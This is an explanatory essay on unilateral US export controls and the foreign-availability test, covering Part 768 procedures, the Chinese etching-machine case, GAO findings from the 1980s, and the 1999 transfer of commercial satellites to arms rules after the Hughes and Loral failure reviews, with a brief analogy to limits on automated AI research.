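# Foreign availability and the cost of technology controls imposed by one country

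## Export controls and the idea of foreign availability

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. Governments use export controls mainly to keep weapons and the technology that goes into them away from states and groups they consider dangerous. A US control is ineffective if buyers can get enough of a comparable item from a non-US source, a condition that US law calls foreign availability. The controlling country's own firms then lose business, while the buyer may lose nothing. American officials, legislators and exporters have argued over this problem since the 1960s, and they most often cite the case of commercial satellites, which came under US arms rules in 1999.

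### The US system and its two lists

Until 1940 the US government had no legal means of stopping peacetime exports of militarily useful goods. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) found that American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan until hostilities were close, and that Japan's military industry in particular seems to have gained from US technology, materials and capital. In July 1940 Congress gave the President power over such exports for two years, and then kept renewing it. By 1949 the US saw the Soviet Union as its adversary. NATO came to rely on better equipment to offset larger Soviet forces, so keeping advanced technology out of Soviet hands became part of the defence strategy.

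The current statute, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, lists more purposes, including keeping items out of weapons proliferation, terrorism and threatening military programmes; preserving the qualitative superiority of US forces; and carrying out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. The same passage permits controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the US economy.

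Two departments do most of the licensing. The State Department regulates defence articles, which appear on the munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and maintains the Commerce Control List. As Fergusson, Kerr and Casey explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), nearly every export of a munitions-list item needs a licence, whoever the customer is, while many dual-use items can go to many destinations without one. The rules also cover foreign products that contain American parts. A foreign manufacturer generally needs a Commerce licence to re-export a product only if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of it, but ITAR requires a licence if the product contains any munitions-list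 component, whatever the component's value.

In 2019, items on the Commerce Control List made up 13.7% of US exports by value, but only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, needed a licence under the dual-use system, according to Fergusson and colleagues. BIS refused just over 1% of some 33,000 applications for tangible goods. That refusal rate is a poor guide to the cost of controls, because exporters who know that BIS will refuse a sale tend not to apply. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that uses records of individual export transactions, finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

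### One supplier or several

A unilateral control is applied by a single country and not by other suppliers, while a multilateral control is applied by the main supplier countries under a joint agreement. The United States and its European allies created the first standing body for multilateral controls, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. An item went on CoCom's lists only if all members agreed, and for the most advanced items every member had to approve each sale to the Soviet bloc. Washington also controlled many items alone. According to the National Academies, the vast majority of these were in areas where the United States held a virtual monopoly. Without such a monopoly, foreign suppliers can make the sales that a unilateral control forbids. The U.S. monopoly faded as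 Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), a report by the audit office of Congress, the United States still controlled 38 categories of industrial goods on its own, and its exporters had to forgo sales that competitors elsewhere were free to make.

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is much looser. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, its 42 participating states (Russia is one, China is not) agree on common lists by consensus, but each state alone decides whether to allow a given sale. Unlike CoCom members, they cannot block one another's exports, but any of them can block an addition to the list, and Russia has done so. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the Russian veto led the EU and a growing number of states to adopt the blocked controls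 themselves. The EU's list of November 2026 extends this practice. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second group of entries from outside the consensus process, mainly on data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment. Formal membership of a regime therefore matters less than whether the countries that make the item apply the same rule.

Some quantitative evidence supports the common view that joint controls work better. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, published by Market Business News, summarises an October 2026 working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who estimate that coordinated controls cut target countries' imports of controlled products substantially more than US controls alone. The estimate comes from a trade model and depends on how well that model captures buyers' ability to switch suppliers,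 which is also the point in dispute when a government considers acting alone.

### The argument for lifting a control

The case against a unilateral control on an available item has a simple structure:

1. The buyer can get an equal item from another country.
2. The control therefore denies the buyer nothing.
3. The control costs the controlling country sales.
4. A government should lift a control that costs something and denies nothing.

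Foreign availability is an argument for decontrol, the removal of the licence requirement. Congress came close to making decontrol automatic in 1988. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that an amendment that year let the government keep a unilateral national security control only on items for which it had found no foreign availability. The present US Code is milder. It describes unilateral controls on widely available items as generally "less effective" and confines them to protecting specific US interests, which leaves considerable room for judgement.

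Suppose a buyer abroad orders 100 precision grinding machines a year at $1 million each. An American firm supplies 60 of them, and a rival in a third country supplies the other 40. The machines are equally good, and the rival has room to make more. The US government then bans the American sales. The buyer orders all 100 machines from the rival and carries on as before, while the American firm loses $60 million a year in sales. That loss is measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the control, in which the rival would still have sold 40 machines. In this case the foreign availability argument is sound, and the control should be lifted.

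Suppose now that the American machine grinds to within one micrometre and the rival's only to within four. If the buyer's car factories need five micrometres and its missile programme needs two, the factories lose nothing by switching, but the missile programme stops. The first premise then fails for the only use that Washington cares about. If the missile parts also needed just five micrometres, the gap in quality would not matter. Whether two items count as equal depends on the use the government fears, so comparing specification sheets is not enough to decide it.

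Exporters have a good reply, which appears in a passage from a 1969 House hearing reproduced by Fergusson and colleagues. Officials might treat the superior quality of a US product as a reason to deny it to the Soviet Union. Company executives answered that this quality had won them the order, and that if they waited for competitors to catch up, they would be shut out of the market for good. A quality gap makes a control both more effective and more expensive, so evidence that defeats the first premise tends to strengthen the third.

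If the rival's machines are instead just as good, but it can make only the 40 a year it already sells, the buyer is 60 machines short and may have to pay more for the 40 it gets. Whether the control serves its purpose then depends on who goes without. If the missile programme needs ten machines, a determined government will give it the first ten, and the shortage will fall on the car factories. A foreign supply that is too small for the buyer's economy can therefore still be enough for its army, in which case the control fails even though it denies the buyer many machines.

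In the last variation, the rival has no machine yet and needs three years to bring one to market. Until then the buyer gets nothing, and the American firm loses all 100 orders a year, worth $300 million in total, because nobody else could have filled them. Once the rival's machine arrives, the original argument applies again, so it is sensible to lift the control then rather than today. Whether the delay is worth $300 million depends on how the controlling country uses those three years.

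The three years may not be fixed, however, because a buyer with $100 million a year to spend and no supplier gives a rival a strong reason to enter the business. Without the control, the rival might have taken six years or never started. Delay is still a respectable aim, and officials told GAO in the 1970s that the United States led the Soviet Union by several years in a number of militarily important technologies. The auditors were not convinced that anyone knew how much of this lead export controls had produced, and they doubted that anyone could find out.

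The fourth premise has its own exceptions. GAO gave the example of leg irons and shackles, whose export the United States controlled in support of its human rights policy. Other countries could supply them, but GAO still thought the lost sales tolerable because the control was meant to keep Americans out of the trade, and foreign supply did not defeat that purpose. A control can also fail when there is no foreign supplier, because buyers may find other ways around it. The same report quotes a 1976 study which found that the Soviet military seemed able to make up for a lack of large computers with time, labour and different doctrine.

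### Three kinds of loss

The controlling country stands to lose more than the phrase "costs sales" in the third premise suggests. Lost sales are the most visible loss, at $60 million a year in the first version of the example, and they can extend well beyond the orders that a government forbids. GAO found that delay and uncertainty in licensing could make an exporter lose a sale even when the licence was eventually granted, because foreign customers began to regard American firms as unreliable suppliers.

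A second loss comes from new foreign competitors, or the growth of existing ones. In the example, the rival goes from 40 machines a year to 100, and the extra orders bring it experience, lower unit costs and a customer who may never return to the original supplier. Re-export rules also give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. A manufacturer whose product contains one ITAR component needs American permission to sell it on, and can avoid this by replacing the component with one from elsewhere, a practice known as design-out. The American supplier then loses business in markets that the control did not target.

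The third is the loss of technical lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Suppose both firms spend a tenth of their revenue on research. Before the control, this buyer paid for $6 million of American research a year and $4 million of the rival's. Afterwards it pays for none of the American research and $10 million of the rival's. If that continues for long enough, the American machine may stop being the better one, and the control will have damaged the advantage it was meant to protect. The U.S. Code addresses this danger. It treats technological leadership as a requirement of national security, ties that leadership to the ability of US firms to compete in global markets, and calls for continuing evaluation of how controls affect both.

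These losses are hard to add together. The $60 million that the American firm loses and the $60 million that its rival gains are the same orders, so counting both as costs would count them twice. The losses also appear at different times. Sales figures change within a year, but a lost lead may take a decade to show, and by then it could have many other causes.

### From exports to research at home

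Automated AI research is the use of AI systems, with little human work, to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This work includes proposing changes to how a model is built or trained, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding from the results what to try next. Research is automated if a person sets a goal and an AI system carries the project through to a finished result, but a programmer who asks an AI system for code and checks it line by line is still doing the research herself. Much real work falls between these cases, so any rule on the subject would have to specify how much human work is allowed before research no longer counts as automated.

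If one government limited this kind of research for fear that AI systems would improve faster than people could test or control them, developers in other countries could continue it. An opponent of the limit could then argue, almost exactly as above, that the research will happen anyway, the limit prevents nothing, and the country that imposes it falls behind. The same three changes of assumption are relevant to the reply. Foreign developers may have AI systems that are worse at research, have too few chips to do much of it, or be some years from being able to do it at all.

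The comparison is imperfect because an export control restricts what a firm sells abroad, whereas this rule would restrict what it does at home. The American firm in the example could still build its grinding machines, use them and sell them to domestic customers. An AI developer under a limit would give up the method itself, so it would first lose its lead and then lose sales as a result. An export control also works by denying goods to a foreign buyer, and this rule would involve no such buyer. The limit would reduce the danger of an accident inside a domestic laboratory whatever other countries do, but foreign research may undo most of the benefit if the danger is a system that could do harm everywhere regardless of who built it.

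Export law applies inside domestic laboratories in one situation. Under the rule on "deemed exports", as Fergusson and colleagues describe it, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country and may need a licence. But the rule depends on who learns of the technology, and the regulations exclude information that arises from fundamental research. A limit on automated AI research would apply to an American laboratory using its own staff and machines, even if no foreigner ever saw the result.

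## How the US government tests whether an item is available abroad

The quality of the rival's machines and the number it could make were assumptions in the grinding-machine example. Officials have to find out both in a real case, and the Commerce Department has had a formal procedure for doing so since the 1980s.

The government's duty to consider foreign availability is a little older than the procedure for testing it. Until the early 1970s, export legislation allowed the government to control an item whether or not other countries sold it, according to a February 1988 GAO report. The Export Administration Act of 1969 originally allowed this too. In 1977 Congress told the President not to control items that other countries could supply unless he determined that national security required it, and the Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this instruction. Under the U.S. Code's *Savings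 provisions* (2014), regulations from the 1969 act stayed in force after 1979 until officials changed them. Congress used the same kind of provision in 2018.

By 1985 Congress wanted fewer products under control and gave Commerce more specific duties. The department had to expand the small foreign availability division it had opened in 1983 into a full office, publish regulations for judging claims, and decide within 90 days whenever one of its technical advisory committees certified that an item was available abroad. The current version of those regulations is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations.

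Part 768 covers only national security controls. It excludes foreign policy controls, such as the one on leg irons, and encryption items that moved from the munitions list. The test compares foreign goods with items on the Commerce Control List, so exporters cannot use it for items on the munitions list, which included commercial satellites from 1999.

### Filing a claim

Anyone may file a claim that an item is available abroad, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* mainly addresses exporters who are losing business to suppliers outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. A technical advisory committee may also certify that an item in its field is available abroad, and the Secretary of Commerce may open a case without a claim or certification.

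A claim should name the foreign product and its maker, compare its performance with the American item, estimate how many the maker produces, and explain how the country of concern can get it. BIS accepts manufacturers' catalogues, trade-press articles, photographs, sales receipts and sworn statements from people who have seen the product working. It also accepts a letter from an official of a foreign company confirming that the company can legally sell the item and would do so. BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, since one document is seldom enough. To open a case, however, it needs only enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist.

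BIS then announces the case in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information. On a claim from a firm or trade association, the Secretary has four months to decide and five to announce the result. The deadline for a committee's certification is 90 days, and a case the Secretary opens on his own initiative has no deadline. These periods start when BIS accepts the evidence, so a claimant may wait some time before they begin.

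Most foreign availability claims ask BIS to decontrol an item for a whole country or group of countries, and a claimant can file one at any time. An exporter whose licence application BIS has refused can instead use foreign availability to contest the refusal within 90 days. If the exporter wins, BIS approves the sale for the quantity and destination on the application, but the control stays in place for everyone else. The control may still work even if refusing that one order achieves nothing, because a foreign rival may be able to fill the order without being able to supply a country's whole military. Part 768 therefore forbids the Secretary to approve a sale on these grounds if that sale would defeat the control.

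The regulation also treats "controlled countries" differently from the rest, but its list of them is outdated. The list includes Russia, China and North Korea, along with five countries that are now NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania. A quicker process applies to countries not on the list. BIS decides within 30 days whether an item qualifies for fast licensing, and the foreign product need only be of "similar" quality. The supplement that should list the qualifying items is empty.

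### The four criteria and the Chinese etching machines

In its guidance, BIS refers exporters to a single past assessment, which concerned anisotropic plasma etching machines, used to make computer chips. These machines cut circuit patterns into silicon wafers with electrically charged gas. They cut mainly in one direction, which keeps the walls of very small features straight. On 16 July 2014 Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI), an industry association, claimed that Chinese firms already made such machines to the standard that the United States controlled. American firms needed a licence to sell theirs to China.

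The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the assessment on 8 September, nearly eight weeks after the claim arrived, and gave the public until 23 September to send in evidence. According to its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the control applied to machines designed or optimised for features of 65 nanometres or less whose etching varied by no more than 10% across the wafer. These machines were controlled because their chips go into radars and satellite communications as well as mobile phone networks.

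BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if all four criteria are met. The first is that the item must be available in fact, meaning the country of concern either makes it or can get it from a third country. For destinations not on the controlled list, Part 768 says a foreign item does not ordinarily count if the buyer can get it only under a national security licence from a government that applies the same control in cooperation with the United States. BIS's guidance applies similar reasoning to members of multilateral regimes. Without this rule, a joint control would appear to fail as soon as one partner licensed a sale. These licensing rules did not complicate the etching case, because China made the machines itself. BIS staff visited a producer in China and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order, where one of the Chinese machines was in use.

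The item must also come from a non-US source, which Part 768 defines as a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States. This definition concerns the seller, but BIS also looks for lists of components and where they came from, because a foreign machine with enough controlled American parts may still fall under US re-export rules, and Washington could then block its sale. In the cases GAO reviewed in the 1980s, Commerce essentially assumed that a product met this criterion unless there was clear evidence of controlled American components. That assumption favours the claimant, although Commerce first searched its licensing records and questioned American manufacturers. For the etching machines, BIS accepted the Chinese source and published nothing about the parts inside.

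A sufficient quantity is the amount that would make the US control ineffective in achieving its purpose. For a controlled country, that is whatever "meets the military needs of that country", so civilian demand is irrelevant. The rival with only 40 grinding machines a year would easily pass this test, because 40 is plenty for the missile programme. BIS does find evidence of civilian use helpful, since a country's military can presumably get an item that its civilian factories use. BIS will also consider evidence that a country is not trying to buy the item in the West, on the theory that a government with a shortage would try to.

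BIS asked the public for figures on Chinese production, sales and exports of the etching machines, and it concluded that the quantity was sufficient. It published no numbers, so readers cannot check this part of the finding. A machine at work in a commercial foundry is good evidence that production had gone beyond prototypes, but visits to one producer and one user cannot show how many machines China could make each year.

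To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List specifies. It must also be similar to the controlled item in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. That last criterion lets BIS compare two machines by the use the government fears, which the micrometre example showed to be necessary. BIS determined that machines meeting the control list's specifications were available in China, and its notice in the Federal Register (2015) describes no further comparison.

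This reasoning has a gap. The control covered every machine for features of 65 nanometres "or less", so a Chinese machine that only just met the specification could justify decontrol of an American machine capable of much finer work. Commerce could avoid this problem by changing a control's technical limits rather than abolishing it, and told GAO in 1987 that it often did so after a positive finding. In the etching case, however, BIS proposed to delete the whole entry. Whether that went too far depends on how well the Chinese machines performed below 65 nanometres, and BIS published no measurements.

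The finding appeared on 9 February 2015, about five months after the assessment began. The assessment met the deadline and was far quicker than most in the 1980s.

### What happens after a finding

If the Secretary finds no foreign availability, the control stays. The claimant can appeal, and can file again if a new supplier appears. If the Secretary finds that the item is available, the government normally removes the control or, in a dispute over a refused licence, approves the sale. The President can still keep the control despite that finding.

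A positive finding takes longer to carry out if the control is multilateral. The etching entry came from the Wassenaar lists, and the United States has committed to controlling everything on them. BIS therefore gave the State Department a proposal to delete the entry, which the department would submit to the Wassenaar members. The members revise their lists at a meeting each December, and the 2014 meeting had already taken place, so the proposal had to wait for the next one.

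The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its licensing rules before the next Wassenaar meeting. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), a rule that took effect on 21 May 2015, ten months after SEMI's claim, made the machines and the related software and technology eligible for License Exception CIV. This exception let firms ship certain items to civilian users without applying for a licence. The rule also included changes to the Wassenaar list, but these date from the December 2014 meeting, before BIS made its proposal, so they do not show how the members responded to it.

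The exception was narrower than BIS's finding that China's own supply met its military needs. That finding implies that refusing sales to the Chinese military achieved nothing, yet those sales still needed a licence. An exception had practical advantages over decontrol. It kept the machines on the control list, as the Wassenaar commitment required, and still covered civilian sales, where most of the commercial benefit of decontrol lay. BIS could also withdraw it by issuing its own rule, without persuading other Wassenaar members to restore a deleted entry.

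A national security override is a decision by the President to keep a control on an item that the Secretary has found to be available. For a claim from industry, the head of any agency may recommend an override. The President must determine that lifting the control would be detrimental to national security, and BIS must then publish the finding, the decision, a short statement of the reasons and an estimate of the economic impact. No other step in the procedure requires the government to publish an estimate of what a control costs. A claimant may submit such figures, but cost is not one of the four criteria.

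An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item to get them to stop. The President can extend it by up to twelve months if he certifies to Congress that the talks are making progress and that lifting the control would still be detrimental. After the talks, BIS may keep the control only to the extent that the talks have removed the foreign supply. If the talks have failed, it must decontrol the item. Nobody can appeal against an override. With five months for the assessment and up to 18 for the override, a control can stay in place for nearly two years after a valid claim is made.

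This arrangement makes sense if the supplier is a third country, because the United States can ask that country to join the control. It makes much less sense when the country of concern produces the item itself. In the etching case, the source country was China, so an override would have obliged American diplomats to ask China to stop supplying its own chip factories. The override could have achieved at most a delay of 18 months.

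### How the test performed in the 1980s

*Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, GAO's March 1987 testimony to Congress, found that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as Congress intended, and that few firms or advisory committees had asked for a determination.

The fuller report that GAO published eleven months later counted 35 assessments begun by July 1987. Commerce had completed nine of them.

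| Result | Cases | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Decontrol | 2 | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| No licence needed under existing rules | 3 | Floppy disks; two types of spectrometer |
| Not available abroad | 4 | Mask alignment systems for chipmaking; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switching systems |

The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months and a median of 12, instead of the intended 90 days. Some of the 26 unfinished cases had been open much longer, the oldest for 47 months. Controls could remain in place even after a positive finding. In July 1986, Commerce found that wafer saws, which slice finished wafers into separate chips, were available abroad, and within a week it lifted the licence requirement for exports to non-communist countries. Exports to the Soviet bloc needed CoCom's agreement, which took another eight months. Commerce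 and Defense disagreed, so it took two of those months to clear the cables instructing American delegates to start the process.

Commerce objected to these figures, saying it had begun 84 assessments and completed 67 by October 1987. That count included studies for CoCom's list reviews, for proposed controls and for foreign policy controls, none of which it published. Only 24 of the 67 concerned decontrol, and some of these had ended within the department without a published decision. GAO counted a case as complete only when a determination appeared in the Federal Register. GAO's measure seems better for judging whether the programme helped exporters, because they could not act on unpublished conclusions.

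Commerce also pointed out that the statute set a 90-day limit only for cases certified by an advisory committee, but its own regulations had set the same standard for claims from firms. The committee cases were also late. The seven that GAO examined, three of them still open, had taken eight months on average.

Gathering evidence was one cause of the delay. Commerce took a median of seven months to collect it and write a first draft, and 28 months in one case. The best evidence would have been the foreign maker's sales and component records and the Soviet bloc's own estimate of its military needs, but neither party was likely to share these with the US government. The foreign availability office was also short of staff, with 19 people for 26 positions. GAO thought the evidence Commerce used was probably the best it could realistically get, but did not judge whether the determinations were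 right.

The other cause was the Defense Department. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to obtain its agreement. GAO nevertheless concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a determination that Defense opposed. Commerce denied this and said that national security required it to consider Defense's arguments fully. The timings support GAO's conclusion, since Commerce published two of its negative findings within a month of hearing from Defense, whereas each of the completed positive ones took at least four months. Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one.

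In another ten cases, Defense had replied but Commerce had not published a result. Commerce had initially found in all ten that the item was available abroad. Defense had replied more than three years earlier in one case and more than two years earlier in two others, but only a few weeks or months earlier in half of the ten. The published results, two decontrols and four negative findings, therefore understate how often Commerce's analysts believed that an item was available. Those results alone would suggest that industry was usually wrong about foreign supply.

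The Commerce and Defense departments did not share their evidence properly. Commerce offered to let Defense read its files at Commerce's offices. Defense said it lacked the staff to do this and wanted copies, but Commerce would not use its resources to photocopy whole case files. GAO reviewed Defense's evidence in two disputed cases and found it generally inconclusive because it rested mainly on what the department's engineers and consultants knew.

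Defense asked the President for an override in four cases, and he declined in three of them: jig grinders, 16-bit microcomputers and wire bonders, which attach fine wires to chips. The White House told Commerce in June 1987 to begin decontrol, but Defense then produced new information which it claimed disproved the availability of wire bonders. Commerce did not lift the licence requirement for sales of certain models to non-communist countries until 23 December.

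These delays probably help explain why so few firms used the test. Only ten of the 35 assessments came from industry claims, and company officials told GAO that firms would not bother to file until the programme produced decontrols. Consistent with this, seven of the ten claims arrived after March 1987, when the first decontrol was completed. The low number of early claims is therefore weak evidence that few controlled items were available abroad.

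Bills that had already passed both houses of Congress would have given Commerce 120 or 180 days to publish its decision on a licence applicant's claim. If Commerce missed the deadline, the exporter would no longer have needed a licence. Part 768 now sets deadlines of four and five months, but missing them does not remove the licence requirement.

### The 2018 act and the force of Part 768

By August 2018, presidents were keeping the 1979 act in effect under emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act, enacted that month, repealed nearly all of it, including the foreign availability provisions. The new law still kept part of the old idea. Besides the "less effective" remark in its policy section, it requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities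 to make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective (U.S. Code, 2019). The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity".

The clause repeats two of the four criteria, quality and quantity, in almost the same words as before, but it omits the consequences. It sets no deadline, does not require the Secretary to decontrol anything, and contains no presidential override with a time limit. The "mechanism" could be either decontrol or an attempt to persuade the foreign supplier to adopt the same control.

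Part 768 still cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the 1979 act as its authority, and the text in force in June 2026 refers throughout to the "former COCOM regime". It remains law because a transition clause in the U.S. Code keeps all export regulations that were in force on 13 August 2018 in effect until officials modify or revoke them under the new act. An exporter can therefore still file a claim, and BIS is still bound by its own deadlines and its promise to decontrol.

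However, the exporter's position is weaker than it was before 2018. Congress used to require decontrol of an available item unless the President intervened, and only Congress could remove that requirement. The detailed duty now rests on a regulation that BIS can rewrite, as long as it keeps some process for assessing foreign items. The limits on the President's override look especially weak, because it is doubtful that a Commerce Department regulation could hold a President to an 18-month limit that Congress has repealed.

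There is little sign that exporters have used the test since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps guidance for claimants online, including response times and an address for submissions, but the only assessment it mentions is the one from 2014–15. Exporters may have filed claims that left no public record, because BIS returns unsupported claims to the sender with its reasons and has to publish a notice only when it opens an assessment.

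The 2018 act has a separate procedure for emerging and foundational technologies, in which officials consider foreign supply before a control begins. Officials from several departments identify technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code requires them to consider the development of the technology in foreign countries, the effect a control may have on its development in the United States, and how effective the control would be in limiting its spread abroad. The public must have a chance to comment.

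These factors are usefully broader than the four criteria because they cover foreign products still in development. Part 768 counts only what a buyer can get now, so it excludes a rival who needs three more years to bring a machine to market. Officials who must consider foreign development can take that rival into account, along with the risk that the control will speed up the rival's work or slow American research. But the act only requires them to consider these things. It does not specify how much foreign progress should rule out a control, and a firm that disagrees with their judgment has no equivalent of a foreign availability claim under this procedure.

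The act also requires the State Department to propose that the multilateral regimes control each technology identified in this way. If a regime has not added the technology to its list within three years, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security justifies continuing the unilateral control. The control does not lapse after three years, and the agency does not have to review it.

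## How commercial satellites came under arms rules in 1999

The State Department began regulating commercial satellites as defence articles in 1976, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020). American makers had little reason to launch them from China until January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded. The government and the satellite companies had both planned to rely on the shuttle. Titan and Delta rockets also failed later that year, so satellite makers began to look for launches abroad, and China offered prices far below those of Western countries.

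China's rockets came from the same industry as its missiles. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999), the Long March rockets shared components with the CSS-4, a nuclear missile that could reach the United States. The Reagan administration still agreed in September 1988 to license satellite launches in China. It required Defense Department monitors to oversee technical discussions between American and Chinese engineers, and the satellite's maker to guard it around the clock. China had to limit the number of launches and charge close to Western prices. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989, Congress prohibited these launches unless the President waived the ban in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton waived it often, and by May 1999 they had authorised 33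 satellites for launch in China. China had launched 28 of them, though some of the launches failed.

### Two transfers to the Commerce Department

By 1990 the United States was the only country that treated communications satellites as munitions. CoCom listed them as dual-use items. That November, President Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the munitions list unless this would endanger national security. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* describes the dispute that followed between the State and Commerce departments. In October 1992 State gave up control of satellites that lacked certain military features, such as resistance to jamming, narrowly focused antennas and restartable motors. Commerce wanted control of the rest too. In 1995 a working group set up by State agreed to shorten the list of sensitive features but refused to hand over the remaining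 satellites, so Commerce appealed to President Clinton. He sided with Commerce in March 1996, and on 5 November Commerce took over the licensing of all fully assembled commercial satellites.

The transfers made it harder for the State and Defense Departments to stop a sale. Previously, State had the legal power to reject an application, and Defense could do so in practice. Under the new process, they voted alongside Commerce and two other agencies, and an outvoted department could appeal as far as the President. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that neither State nor Defense ever appealed a decision on a satellite.

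The 1992 transfer also caused confusion about whether monitors were required. Commerce believed that satellites on its own list did not need them, but State and Defense disagreed. In 1995 and 1996, China launched three satellites built by the American company Hughes Electronics with no Defense monitor involved. An executive order of October 1996 allowed Defense to send monitors to every launch campaign.

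### The failure reviews

Chinese rocket failures destroyed three American-built satellites between December 1992 and February 1996. Engineers from the American companies helped investigate the failures and, in doing so, gave China advice about its rockets. The House Select Committee concluded in *Satellite Launches in the PRC* that Hughes's disclosures after the 1992 failure went beyond what its licence allowed. Hughes claimed that officials had cleared the disclosures in advance, but neither the company nor the agencies had kept records that fully supported this.

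On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar 2, another Hughes satellite. Insurers asked for an investigation, and Hughes engineers worked closely with their Chinese counterparts. They recommended changes to the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch. They also shared methods of coupled loads analysis, which calculates whether a rocket will survive the forces of flight and is equally useful for missiles. Commerce alone approved the release of Hughes's written analysis. The meetings required a State licence under the rules of the time, but neither Hughes nor Commerce told State about them.

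On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral, veered off course straight after lift-off and crashed into a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the toll at about 100. Great Wall, the Chinese launch company, blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the rocket's guidance unit. Insurers wanted an outside opinion before covering more launches, so a senior Loral scientist chaired a review committee that included engineers from Hughes and other aerospace firms. The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing without a US monitor. In May, Loral sent its preliminary report to Great Wall without State Department approval.

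That report named two other possible sources of the fault and recommended testing all three. Great Wall began testing one of the alternatives, the follow-up frame, about ten days after it received the report. By September it had dropped its original explanation and announced that the failure had started in the follow-up frame.

The Intelsat 708 crash happened under a State Department licence, almost nine months before the 1996 transfer to Commerce, not after it as Hoffner says. The committee had also finished its meetings by the time Commerce took over. Lax licensing at Commerce therefore cannot explain this leak. The Apstar 2 review is much better evidence against Commerce, which approved a document that State and Defense should have seen.

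### What Congress feared and what it knew

In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes, and that a classified Pentagon analysis had found harm to national security. Kan's report for Congress, *China* (2003), recounts allegations that President Clinton had approved another Loral launch that February despite strong opposition from the Justice Department. Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996.

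The Senate Intelligence Committee opened an inquiry, and in June 1998 the House created a select committee, known as the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox. In October the Cox Committee widened its work to cover possible espionage at US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment of its findings published at Stanford University. Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999 that same month, more than two months before the Cox Committee approved its classified report on 30 December. Both committees published their findings in May 1999, after the new satellite rules had taken effect.

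Members of Congress feared that American advice would make Chinese nuclear missiles more reliable and accurate. They also worried that China would pass better missiles on to countries such as Iran and Pakistan, to which it had sold missile technology before. These fears were reasonable because some Long March rockets used the same boosters as Chinese intercontinental missiles. Great Wall's change of mind suggests that the Loral committee's advice mattered, and the Defense Department concluded that the advice had very likely led China to the true cause of the crash. Kan notes that China reported 27 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and the end of 2002. That record fits the view that American help made the rockets more reliable, but China was also making its own improvements, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the reviews.

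Loral said in May 1998 that its committee had merely agreed with the Chinese finding of a defective solder joint, which it called a "low-tech" matter. The claim that the committee merely agreed is hard to accept, because the Chinese finding changed after the review. The "low-tech" description has some merit, since Great Wall eventually traced the failure to deteriorating wire connections in an amplifier, and learning about one bad connection would not help a missile programme much. Government reviewers worried more that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure, because they could use those methods on any rocket or missile.

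The evidence of harm to the United States was much weaker than the evidence of a leak. In a narrow review of missile proliferation in June 1996, the CIA found no significant missile know-how in the Loral committee's report. The Defense Department thought the Apstar 2 review had probably not changed the strategic balance, although it still considered the review a breach of US policy. The Senate committee found no evidence of American technology in China's deployed intercontinental missiles, most of which predated the launches of US satellites. It thought help from other foreign sources had probably mattered more. Its warning about future missiles depended on the assumption that China would transfer improvements to them from its space rockets wherever practicable. That assumption was plausible, and a government cannot always wait for proof that an adversary has improved a nuclear missile before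 it acts.

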